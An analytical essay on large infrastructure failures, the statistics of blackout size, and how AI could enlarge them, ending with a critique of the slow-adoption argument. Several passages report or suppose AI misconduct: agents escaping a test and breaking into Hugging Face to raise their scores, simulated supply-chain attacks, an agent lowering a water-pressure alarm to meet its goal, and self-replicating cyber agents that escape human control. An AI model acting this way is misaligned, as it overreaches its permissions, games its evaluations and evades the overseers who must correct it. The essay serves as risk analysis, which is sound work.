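Spain officially confirmed seven deaths from the 2025 blackout, and *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* attributes about 160 more to it. That estimate is uncertain. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with a 95% confidence interval of −35 to 330, which includes zero. The increase was clearer among people aged 65 to 84.

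Anderson and Bell (2012) found that accidental deaths in New York rose by 122% during the blackout, and deaths from disease rose by 25%. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists broken lifts, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies among the possible reasons.

In February 2021 a severe cold spell froze power stations and gas wells in Texas just as demand for heating soared. Some gas facilities then lost electricity and sent less fuel to the power stations, which reduced the power supply further. The grid operator had to cut off millions of people to keep supply and demand in balance. A joint investigation by the federal energy regulator and the body that sets American grid standards found that the grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles a second, stayed below 59.4 for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes at that level, generators could have disconnected to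 avoid damage and brought down the whole grid. Texas came within 4 minutes and 37 seconds of that limit. Officials said a total collapse could have left people without power for weeks or months.

The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from hypothermia. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 deaths based on excess mortality, the method used for the other figures in the table.

Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid on September 20, 2017. Supplies had to come by sea, debris blocked roads, and the island's power company was bankrupt. Nearly half of its customers still had no electricity at the end of December, and the last waited almost 11 months. The government had counted 64 deaths when researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 people had died because of the hurricane over about six months. A Harvard-led survey gave a higher but much less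 certain estimate of 4,645, and attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

The hurricane also killed people in ways unrelated to electricity, so the table overstates the effect of the long outage. Comparing places that went through the same storm gives a better estimate. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma and found that mortality among residents of homes that lost power was roughly 25% higher after a week and 10% higher after 30 days. Weather and timing matter as well as the length of an outage. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found little effect on mortality in the Tokyo area. Still, the death rate in Puerto Rico was about 80 times that in New York, and a few months without reliable refrigeration, clean water or dialysis could plausibly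 explain much of the gap.

### How likely a much larger blackout is

None of these events rules out a far larger one. Blackout sizes seem to have a heavy tail, which means that very large events are rare but much more likely than under a bell curve. Analysts often describe such a tail with a power law,

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

Here *X* is the size of a blackout, *x_min* is the size above which the rule applies, and *a* is the tail exponent, which determines how quickly large blackouts become rare. If *a* is 1.3, a blackout ten times larger is about 5% as likely (10^(−1.3)).

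That value comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), which analysed 211 American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. They report an exponent of 2.3, give or take 0.3, for the density, which is the relative frequency of blackouts at each exact size. The exponent for the chance of exceeding a given size is one less, or 1.3. Using 2.3 in the formula above would make a tenfold larger blackout look ten times rarer than it should.

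The rule applied only to blackouts that affected more than about 230,000 customers. There were 59 of these in 19 years, or about three a year, and the largest cut off 7.5 million customers. The rule can also produce an estimate for a blackout of 23 million customers, or perhaps 55 million people, slightly more than lost power in 2003.

| Tail exponent *a* | Share of blackouts above 230,000 customers that would exceed 23 million | Average wait |
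|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1% | 32 years |
| 1.3 | 0.25% | 130 years |
| 1.6 | 0.06% | 510 years |

All three exponents lie within the stated margin of error, but the wait they imply varies sixteenfold. The choice of curve matters even more. Clauset and colleagues, whose data ended in 2002, the year before the great blackout of 2003, could not rule out a log-normal curve, which also has a heavy tail, or even an exponential one, which does not. They warn that curves fitting the observed data equally well can give enormously different answers far beyond it. An exponential curve with the same average would put the chance that one of these blackouts exceeds 23 million customers below one in a trillion.

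Evidence that blackout sizes follow a power law is mixed. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found only moderate support for a power law in two of its three measures of severity, and the law explained very few of the events. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) found a tail exponent of 1.31 in American blackouts from 2002 to 2018, close to the 1.37 for the populations of American cities. The paper argues that a few blackouts are huge because a few cities are huge.

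If that explanation is right, the size of blackouts must have an upper limit, because a blackout can't affect more customers than a grid has. North America has several grids that run independently, with only limited links between them, and no grid spans the world. But that limit is high. In July 2012 a failure in India cut power to a region with more than 600 million people, though most of them had it back within a day.

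A heavy tail in the number of customers affected also doesn't imply a heavy tail in the number of deaths, because the most widespread blackouts have not been the longest. *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (Lloyd's, 2015) ranks American outages from 2002 to 2014 by duration. The longest, after a wildfire, lasted 23 days but affected only 108,000 customers. Hurricane Ike came closer to causing an outage that was both long and widespread, with outages of 19 days that affected millions.

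### Modelled worst cases

Insurers model disasters to estimate what they would cost. *Business Blackout* (2015) presents a scenario that University of Cambridge researchers developed for Lloyd's, the London insurance market. In it, hackers damage generators in the northeastern United States, causing a blackout that affects 93 million people across 15 states and Washington, D.C.

| Version | Generators damaged | Time to restore 90% of the area | Lost output over five years |
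|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 weeks | $243 billion |
| Longer outage | 50 | 3 weeks | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | $1,024 billion |

The scenario assumes that the attackers get into more than 100 sites without being caught, that utilities keep undamaged generators switched off until they understand what happened, and that repair remains possible. In the standard version, about half the area has power again within three days. The main report describes deaths from heat, accidents and failed hospital generators, but gives no total.

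Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable but places it within the 1-in-200-year risks that insurers must be able to survive. The outage records in the appendix are a poor basis for that judgement. In one entry, a thunderstorm cuts off 330,000 megawatts and 153 million customers in part of the region the scenario covers, but the entire region has 93 million people and a peak demand of 194,000 megawatts.

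A later scenario about payments, in Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost*, begins with hackers putting malicious code into software that financial firms use to confirm transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Lloyd's of London*. The world economy loses $2.3 trillion over five years in the mildest version and $16 trillion in the most severe, with a full recovery by the third year. Lloyd's puts the annual probability at 1 in 30 for the mildest version and 1 in 1,000 for the most severe.

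The first probability looks too high. It implies a 29% chance per decade of an attack costing 230 times as much as NotPetya. Lloyd's itself says most payment firms run their own software and may share few dependencies, so only an extremely sophisticated attack could bring down the system. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that the British government has also judged a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

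### What a global catastrophe would require

Infrastructure failures have passed the size threshold in California's law several times. The 2003 blackout killed more than 50 people in New York alone, and NotPetya cost far more than $1 billion, although much of that was lost business rather than damaged property. No failure has come near Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe. The death toll in Puerto Rico, the highest in this section, would have to be about 3,400 times larger to reach 10 million, and NotPetya's cost would have to be 1,000 times larger to reach $10 trillion. The most severe payment scenario from Lloyd's passes the financial threshold, but it describes a deep recession followed by recovery, with a loss of perhaps 3% of world output over five years, rather than mass death.

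If the whole world had suffered Puerto Rico's death rate, about 7.4 million people would have died, which is below 10 million. At ten times that rate, an outage would have to cover 1.1 billion people to kill 10 million. A global catastrophe would therefore need an outage that was both very widespread and very long, and it could last that long only if something blocked repair. For example, attackers might destroy many large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, or a fault might return whenever engineers restarted the system.

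Perrow thought that the combinations of conditions that turn an accident into a catastrophe were very rare. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the American government later counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None of them was as deadly, because the wind, the time of day or some other condition was different.

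However, how far a failure spreads, how long it lasts and whether repair is blocked are less independent of one another than the wind and the time of day. A wide blackout hampers repair crews and leaves fewer places able to send help. Spain drew power from France and Morocco, Puerto Rico received crews and equipment from the American mainland, and Maersk recovered its missing data from Ghana. A failure that also hit every place able to help would probably last much longer and kill a larger share of the people affected than any of these did.

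## How AI could make infrastructure failures larger

The argument that AI amplifies the danger of infrastructure failure has four premises:

1. Essential services share software and suppliers.
2. AI makes their failures more frequent, more simultaneous or longer.
3. Repair and defence do not keep pace.
4. The resulting damage passes a catastrophic threshold.

The CrowdStrike and NotPetya failures support the first premise, since each spread through a product that many organizations used. The evidence for the other premises depends on how AI contributes to a failure. Attackers could use it to break into more systems, an AI system could do damage that nobody asked for, or many operators could rely on the same model.

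### Military AI cyber agents

In June 2025, Dubber and Lazar defined a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and executes cyber operations. A government might tell such an agent to disrupt another country's election, and the agent would choose the targets, break in and decide when to strike without further orders.

Dubber and Lazar went through the seven stages that security analysts use to describe a cyberattack, from studying the target to doing the damage. They concluded that AI tools could already handle the first six stages with little or no help. The last was harder because the agent had to decide what to do inside an unfamiliar network. There was no public evidence that anyone had deployed an agent that could handle all seven.

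Dubber and Lazar give two reasons to expect AI agents to do more damage than the cyberattacks criminals already carry out. First, states would aim the agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to cut off an enemy's essential services is a powerful form of pressure. A weaker state might even set an agent to retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed, much like the Soviet Perimeter system. Second, an agent could copy itself onto computers in many countries and replace any copies that defenders removed. Such an agent might keep running for years after escaping human control, whereas a robot tank would soon run out of fuel.

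Dubber and Lazar dispute the objection that such an agent would be too fragile to work unsupervised. They argue that network traffic follows published formats, so an agent has less to misinterpret than a robot on a battlefield. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms with no ability to adapt, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. They also dispute that a large AI model would be easy to spot as it copied itself, because thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of company networks unnoticed. They doubt that a ban would work, because states can deny using cyberweapons and the weapons can leak. NotPetya's makers, for example, used a US National Security Agency (NSA) hacking tool that a group called the Shadow Brokers had published.

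The reply about size is only partly convincing. A copy of a large model is much easier to hide than to run, because running it takes many specialized chips, and their owner would probably notice the extra load. Dubber and Lazar accept that communication delays would slow an agent spread across distant machines, and they expect the technology to take a few more years. Their definition of catastrophe also includes no number, so they don't have to explain how a program that is hard to remove would kill a given number of people.

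### What AI models have broken into

To attack a computer through a software flaw, someone must first write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the computer's owner has not allowed. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI agents could do this, using 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary programs, in the engine that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and in the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to take control of the target and retrieve a hidden code. A separate AI agent checked that the exploit used the intended flaw rather than an easier one.

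| Type of software | Tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (21%) | 71 (14%) |
| Browser engine | 185 | 38 (21%) | 27 (15%) |
| Linux core | 193 | 12 (6%) | 22 (11%) |
| Total | 898 | 157 (17%) | 120 (13%) |

These were the two best results in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from the same company as Mythos, solved only 15 tasks. The agents had an easier job than many real attackers, because they started from a known flaw and the main test ran without standard protections such as shuffling a program's layout in memory. With those protections on, success rates fell substantially but stayed above zero.

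The scores soon went out of date. By June a specialized version of GPT-5.5 had reached 39.5% on the same benchmark, according to CyberMaterial. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "Critical" hacking ability, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI defines this level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

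Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested whole break-ins rather than single exploits. Its specialists spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

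This result narrows the gap that Dubber and Lazar identified in 2025, since the models worked out their own route through an unfamiliar network. But the test was in some ways easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. Despite its name, Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company doing commercial research, not a power station, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026).

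In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the companies making this forecast sell both AI models and defences against such attacks.

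### From a computer to a machine

Breaking into a water company's office network doesn't give an attacker control of its pumps. The pumps often run on a separate network with specialized controllers, and the attacker has to learn what each controller does. Many machines also have physical safeguards that software can't override, such as a valve that opens by itself when pressure gets too high.

Ukraine's experience shows how much manual operation can help. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the computer networks of three regional power companies opened circuit breakers remotely and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power to everyone within about six hours.

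This defence depends on having enough staff. Suppose a country has 100 repair crews, and each needs three hours to reach a substation and restart it. If attackers switch off 30 substations, the crews can restart them all in three hours. If AI lets the attackers switch off 3,000, each crew has to visit 30, which takes 90 hours, or nearly four days, even though the attack on each site is no more sophisticated. Crews also need to be able to run the equipment by hand, and companies that have automated it for years may have few people left who can.

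Physical protection is weaker where the protective equipment is a computer. Many transformers and generators now rely on digital protection that engineers can adjust remotely. In a 2007 test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator using only computer commands. Destroying a transformer or generator does far more harm than switching it off, because replacements take so long to arrive.

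An attacker may be able to stop a service without controlling the machines that run it. When criminals locked the office computers of the American company Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the company shut down its own fuel pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline supplied almost half of the East Coast's fuel and stayed shut for about five days. A company may shut down a service if it can't tell how far an intruder has got or can't bill its customers.

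### Flaws that defenders found first

People who fix software flaws can use AI to find them, just as attackers can. This worked well in an October 2026 emergency involving PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, another group used AI to develop exploits that could have taken over most of those sites. The group told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the largest web hosts received fixes before the public release on October 21.

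*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that widespread activity targeting the flaws began soon after the release, but Whittaker wrote on October 30 that the initial wave of mass hacks many had expected had not come. Whittaker thinks luck also played a part, because the flaws were hard to exploit and most attackers had failed to work out how. The first known attempt to exploit them came on October 17, four days before the public fixes, so the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

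Many website operators were badly prepared. They spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked, as InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes. Many servers were still unpatched at the end of the month.

The second case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves who sent it. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public. They had already told the American government about them, and they are withholding the details. The newest American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share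 the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

The NSA called the encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat (The Rupture Brief, *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*, 2026). Both assessments could be true if the flaws are serious but hard to exploit.

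The timing was fortunate, because the replacement standards already existed. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already changing them. He added that this would not hold if AI broke the new codes too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview that month to weaken HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. HAWK was not protecting any working systems.

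Secrecy gives defenders only limited time. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, so a third group could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI also note that laboratories outside the United States are doing research.

In both cases, defenders had a fix before any known disaster. But a fix protects only the systems that receive it, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 security fixes for the Firefox browser. In a separate test on flaws in the core of an operating system, it built another eight, each within about 5.7 hours.

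Defenders are often much slower than attackers, because they have to check that a fix won't crash anything and many fixes require a shutdown. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to turn a published fix into an exploit and now need six hours. A web company that installs fixes within a day used to be safe, and is now exposed for up to 18 hours per flaw. A water company that waits 90 days for its next planned shutdown used to be exposed for 60 days per flaw, and is now exposed for nearly 90.

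If AI also raises the number of flaws found each year from 10 to 30, the water company's yearly exposure, added up across all flaws, rises from 600 days to about 2,700. The company could become less safe even if defenders found all 30 flaws first. In the long run, finding more flaws might make it safer, because software contains a limited number of them, but only if programmers remove old flaws faster than they add new ones.

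The claim that AI favours defenders is least convincing for equipment that operators update slowly or never. A controller in a pumping station may stay in use for 20 years, and its manufacturer may no longer exist. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. It sees a realistic possibility that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences do not improve.

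### AI systems that act without orders

An AI system could also cause a failure that no attacker intended. The best-known example so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. They were looking for information that would raise their test scores, and they found some.

The attack's immediate consequences were limited, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The models gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal data and credentials, and Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. California's SB 53 did not require the disclosure because the incident fell far below the law's threshold.

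The scale of the activity was more striking than the damage. An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 700 agents took part (reported in Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*). OpenAI blamed several of its agents' behaviors, including persisting with tasks that seemed impossible and adopting one another's goals.

People disagree about what the incident means. OpenAI called it a warning shot, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face its implications. The security researcher Nathan Hamiel was more sceptical. *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* (2026) accepted that AI is making real advances in hacking, but argued that the world's complexity confounds predictions about where they will lead. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, speaking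 to Muncaster's magazine, blamed the humans who designed the test and lowered its safeguards.

Thomas is probably right about responsibility, but that offers little reassurance about infrastructure, because humans also decide how much access an AI system gets at a power company. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher who used to audit nuclear plants, told Booth that nuclear plants often physically disconnect their most important systems from the internet, whereas OpenAI's test environment was still connected to a service for downloading software. Physical disconnection prevents an AI model from breaking out over the network, but smaller utilities often want remote access because they can't afford staff at every site.

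The models attacked Hugging Face because it had something useful for their task. They would have had no such reason to attack a power grid. The danger is greater when an AI system already works inside a utility. Suppose a water company tells an AI agent to reduce how much electricity its pumps use. The agent finds that a low-pressure alarm keeps making it switch the pumps back on, so it sets the alarm to go off at a lower pressure. Pressure falls, and dirty groundwater seeps into the pipes. The agent could do this without breaking into anything because the company had given it permission to change settings.

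A company could prevent this by letting the agent recommend changes but not make them, or by putting the alarm on equipment the agent can't reach. These precautions are cheap and effective at a single plant, but they become harder to maintain as operators give agents more work, because a person who has to approve thousands of sensible changes will probably stop checking them closely.

An agent could also cause damage far from where it works by altering shared software. In simulations by the UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra created fake identities and added malicious code to open-source projects, but it touched no real systems (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). A real change of this kind could reach thousands of organizations through an ordinary update, much as NotPetya did.

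Nobody knows how often such incidents happen outside tests. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. Laws with such a high threshold for disclosure won't cover most of these incidents, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that they are rare.

### Many operators, one model

AI could make infrastructure failures larger without any attack or disobedience if many operators relied on the same model. Suppose ten water companies each use a different system to control their treatment plants, and each system fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is

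0.01^10 = 10^−20,

which means that it would almost certainly never happen in the lifetime of the universe. If all ten use one service that fails on 1% of days, they all fail together on 1% of days, or between three and four times a year.

Sharing a service makes the companies fail on the same days, but each company still fails just as often, and the group still averages one failure every ten days. With separate systems, at least one company fails on 9.6% of days (1 − 0.99^10), but its neighbours can nearly always send engineers and bottled water. With a shared service, all ten fail together on 1% of days, and none can help the others.

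Sharing even one component can make the companies much more likely to fail together. Suppose only a tenth of each company's failures come from a shared component, and the rest are independent. All ten then fail together on about 0.1% of days, or roughly once every three years. That is less often than with a fully shared service, but 10^17 times as often as with independent systems. If a company buys its own servers and hires its own staff but uses the same AI model as everyone else, most of its ordinary failures are independent, but a failure of the model can still take down all the companies at once.

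A more reliable shared service would not necessarily solve this. If it fails on only 0.1% of days, each company has a tenth as many failures as before, and managers would rightly see a great improvement. But all ten companies would still fail together about once every three years, which would almost never happen with separate systems. Years of better everyday performance could therefore hide a growing risk of a very large failure.

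Copies of a model tend to make the same errors because they have the same internal numbers, learned from the same data. If that data contained few examples of some unusual situation, every copy will be bad at handling it. One model can still give different answers to the same question, as the nuclear wargames showed, so the copies won't always fail together. This chance variation can protect some operators from an error the model makes occasionally, but gives little protection against one it makes consistently.

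The effect is easiest to see with forecasts. Suppose ten grid operators use AI to predict the next day's electricity demand, and each prediction is typically wrong by 100 megawatts. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the combined error will typically be

√10 × 100 ≈ 316 megawatts.

If all ten operators use the same model and an unusual heatwave causes it to make the same error everywhere, the errors add up to 1,000 megawatts. Operators who had planned to buy electricity from one another would have none to spare. An attacker could exploit the same weakness, because false data that causes an error in one copy will probably cause it in the others.

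Operators can reduce the danger by using more than one supplier. Hugging Face's defenders used a Chinese open-source model when they responded to OpenAI's agents, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). An operator that has downloaded such a model can keep using it if an American supplier's service fails. A supplier can also undo a bad update quickly, as CrowdStrike did after 78 minutes.

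These remedies work less well when apparent alternatives depend on the same underlying system. Two AI products with different names may run on the same model or in the same data centre, and their suppliers may not tell customers. British guidance advises organizations to list the software and cloud services they depend on, according to Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*. But a list helps only if it includes the shared model or data centre, and no single operator can see what all the others have bought.

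A bad instruction may also damage equipment before the supplier can fix the fault, even if the fix is quick. An operator can restart a bank's payment service with few lasting effects, but cannot restart a burnt-out transformer.

### What AI would have to add to reach a global catastrophe

AI could plausibly help cause a disaster that passes California's size threshold. The 2003 blackout passed it in New York alone, and any of the three routes could cause an outage of that size. But for an outage to kill ten million people, it would probably have to cover about a billion people, and something would have to block repair for months.

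The failure of a shared AI service could be widespread enough for a catastrophe if countries with more than a billion people relied on it to run power or water systems. It would be less likely to last long enough, since engineers could switch the service off and go back to older methods, provided they had kept the equipment and the skills. An attacker who destroyed transformers in many countries could cause a lasting outage, but would need to get past different controllers and protective devices in each one. AI reduces the expertise this takes, though nobody has shown that it can carry out the whole attack.

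The agents that Dubber and Lazar describe could in theory supply both, by spreading across the world and attacking again whenever engineers restored a service. But engineers could rebuild a local system from clean copies and keep it off the network. Dubber and Lazar recommend preparing for this by dividing networks into separate parts, keeping manual controls and storing important records on paper. They note that security experts have given similar advice for years, and that many operators have not followed it because of the cost.

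AI could also make large outages rarer or shorter by spotting weaknesses in a grid before it fails or planning repairs faster than a human team. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how AI can strengthen systems, detect intruders and automate the response to an attack. A system that noticed the alarms had gone silent in Ohio in 2003 might have given operators more than an hour to prevent the blackout. But this help is most valuable in a long emergency, when the data centres that run the AI could also lose power or their connection to the people making repairs.

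## The argument that slow adoption limits the damage

An AI model can help cause a blackout or a war only if somebody has connected it to something that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor rest their case against sudden AI catastrophe on this point. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in control. Their argument runs:

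1. AI does harm when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. AI spreads slowly in work where mistakes are costly.
3. Slow spread exposes errors while they are still small and gives governments time to make rules.
4. So AI is unlikely to cause a sudden catastrophe, and resilience is a better defence than restricting who can have powerful AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as roughly the midpoint of the outcomes they expect, and they decline to attach probabilities to it.

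The first premise holds for most products, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, with no customer involved. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test with a route to the internet is already a kind of use. The premise would then hold, but developers could cause harm before the slow adoption described in the second premise had begun.

### From invention to diffusion

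Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social effects into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, for example a program that plans maintenance for power companies. Adoption is one company's decision to use the program, and diffusion is the spread of its use through the industry. Invention can advance suddenly, but the later stages depend on contracts, training, laws and habits.

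Their main evidence about high-stakes work comes from about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because nobody can foresee all the ways a complex model might fail. A sepsis warning tool from the health software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which helped the tool identify sepsis in past patients' records but not in patients whom nobody had yet diagnosed.

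The sepsis tool is weak evidence for slow adoption because hospitals were already using it widely when outside researchers published its failures in 2021. Self-driving cars are better evidence. They took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much driving developers could risk at each step.

### How electricity reached the factories

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite, nearly 40 years passed before electricity made a visible difference to American productivity.

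David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain the delay. In older factories, water or steam power turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Many owners added electric motors to turn sections of the shafts, because scrapping a working plant made no financial sense. The large gains came when they built single-storey factories with a motor on each machine and arranged the machines in the order of the work. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

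From 1919 to 1929, manufacturing output grew by more than 5% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. For about three decades before that, the figure was less than 1%. Ten years of growth at 5% add up to a gain of 63%, compared with 35% for thirty years at 1%. David and Wright credit electricity, but also the rise in wages after mass immigration from Europe ended, which gave employers a reason to use labour better.

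This is strong evidence that a useful technology can take decades to produce large benefits, but weaker evidence about how soon it can cause harm. A factory owner needed a new building to gain much from electricity, but one bad wire could start a fire. Overhead wires were killing people in New York by 1889, three decades before the productivity boom.

Those deaths came a few at a time, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. A failure like the 2003 blackout became possible only after tens of millions of people depended on connected grids. Slow adoption postponed the largest failures and gave engineers time to prepare for them, but during that time other people got rid of the alternatives.

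### Safety races that regulation ended

Competition might make companies careless, but Narayanan and Kapoor see this as an old problem that regulation is known to fix. In their account, companies compete by cutting corners when other people bear the cost of accidents and customers can't judge the danger, and they stop once regulators make them bear that cost. Their examples include steamboats, meatpacking and aviation.

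| American industry | Starting point | Major safety law | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | First lasting commercial service, 1807 | Steamboat Act, 1852 | 45 years |
| Meatpacking | Chicago's Union Stock Yards open, 1865 | Meat Inspection Act, 1906 | 41 years |
| Aviation | First powered flight, 1903 | Air Commerce Act, 1926 | 23 years |

Boiler explosions on steamboats killed more than 2,000 Americans before 1852. An 1838 law was too weak to stop them, but an 1852 law required pressure tests and licensed engineers, and deaths fell. The overloaded *Sultana* still blew up on the Mississippi in 1865, killing more than 1,000 people.

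The journalist Derek Thompson describes the pattern as an early period of "safety chaos" before regulations catch up. Many steamboat passengers died in that period, but society could survive it because each boiler explosion killed only the people nearby, and inspectors could learn from the wreck. If a shared flaw had made every boiler in the country explode on the same day, inspectors would have had no earlier wrecks to learn from.

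Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, where the cautious company Waymo leads and its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. They accept that things have gone worse with social media, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. AI may often have the same problem. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. An engineer can trace an explosion to a weak boiler plate, but may be unable to say why a model made a mistake.

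Rare failures are a further difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has done well in lesser ones. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would never get a more important job. This process should catch frequent mistakes, but a long clean record says surprisingly little about rare ones. If a system has a chance *p* of a serious failure each day, the chance of *n* days without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives

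*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

which is the highest failure rate that a clean record of *n* days leaves plausible at 95% confidence. To show that its AI system fails less than once in 10,000 days, a water company would need about 30,000 days without a failure, or 82 years. A hundred companies using the same system could collect that record in 300 days, but all hundred would then depend on it. And 300 mild days would tell them little about how it behaves in a heatwave.

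### Fast weapons and slow poisons

Nuclear fission went from discovery to Hiroshima in less than seven years. The American government funded, built and used the bomb itself, so it did not have to wait for millions of people to change their habits. It also needed very few bombs. Slow adoption offers almost no protection against a technology that can do great harm in a single use, though it does offer protection against one that must be widespread first.

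Leaded petrol is a different kind of counterexample. It went on sale in 1923, and the next year several workers who made its lead additive died of lead poisoning. Doctors therefore knew the additive was poisonous, but the industry disputed that exhaust fumes would harm the public, and a government committee found no good reason for a ban. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. At that rate, leaded petrol would kill 10 million people, Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe, in under nine years.

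In 1974, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs two years later. That quick response supports Narayanan and Kapoor's faith in rules, but CFC use had grown for four decades before anyone noticed the danger.

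Whether slow spread helps depends on how long people take to notice the harm. If use doubles every *D* years and people take *L* years to notice, use grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

If people take ten years to notice a technology's harm, its use grows fourfold in that time if it doubles every five years, and about a thousandfold if it doubles every year. Slower adoption therefore does limit the damage. But even a slowly adopted technology can reach most of the world if the harm goes unnoticed for 40 years, or if people argue about it for another 40 years after noticing it.

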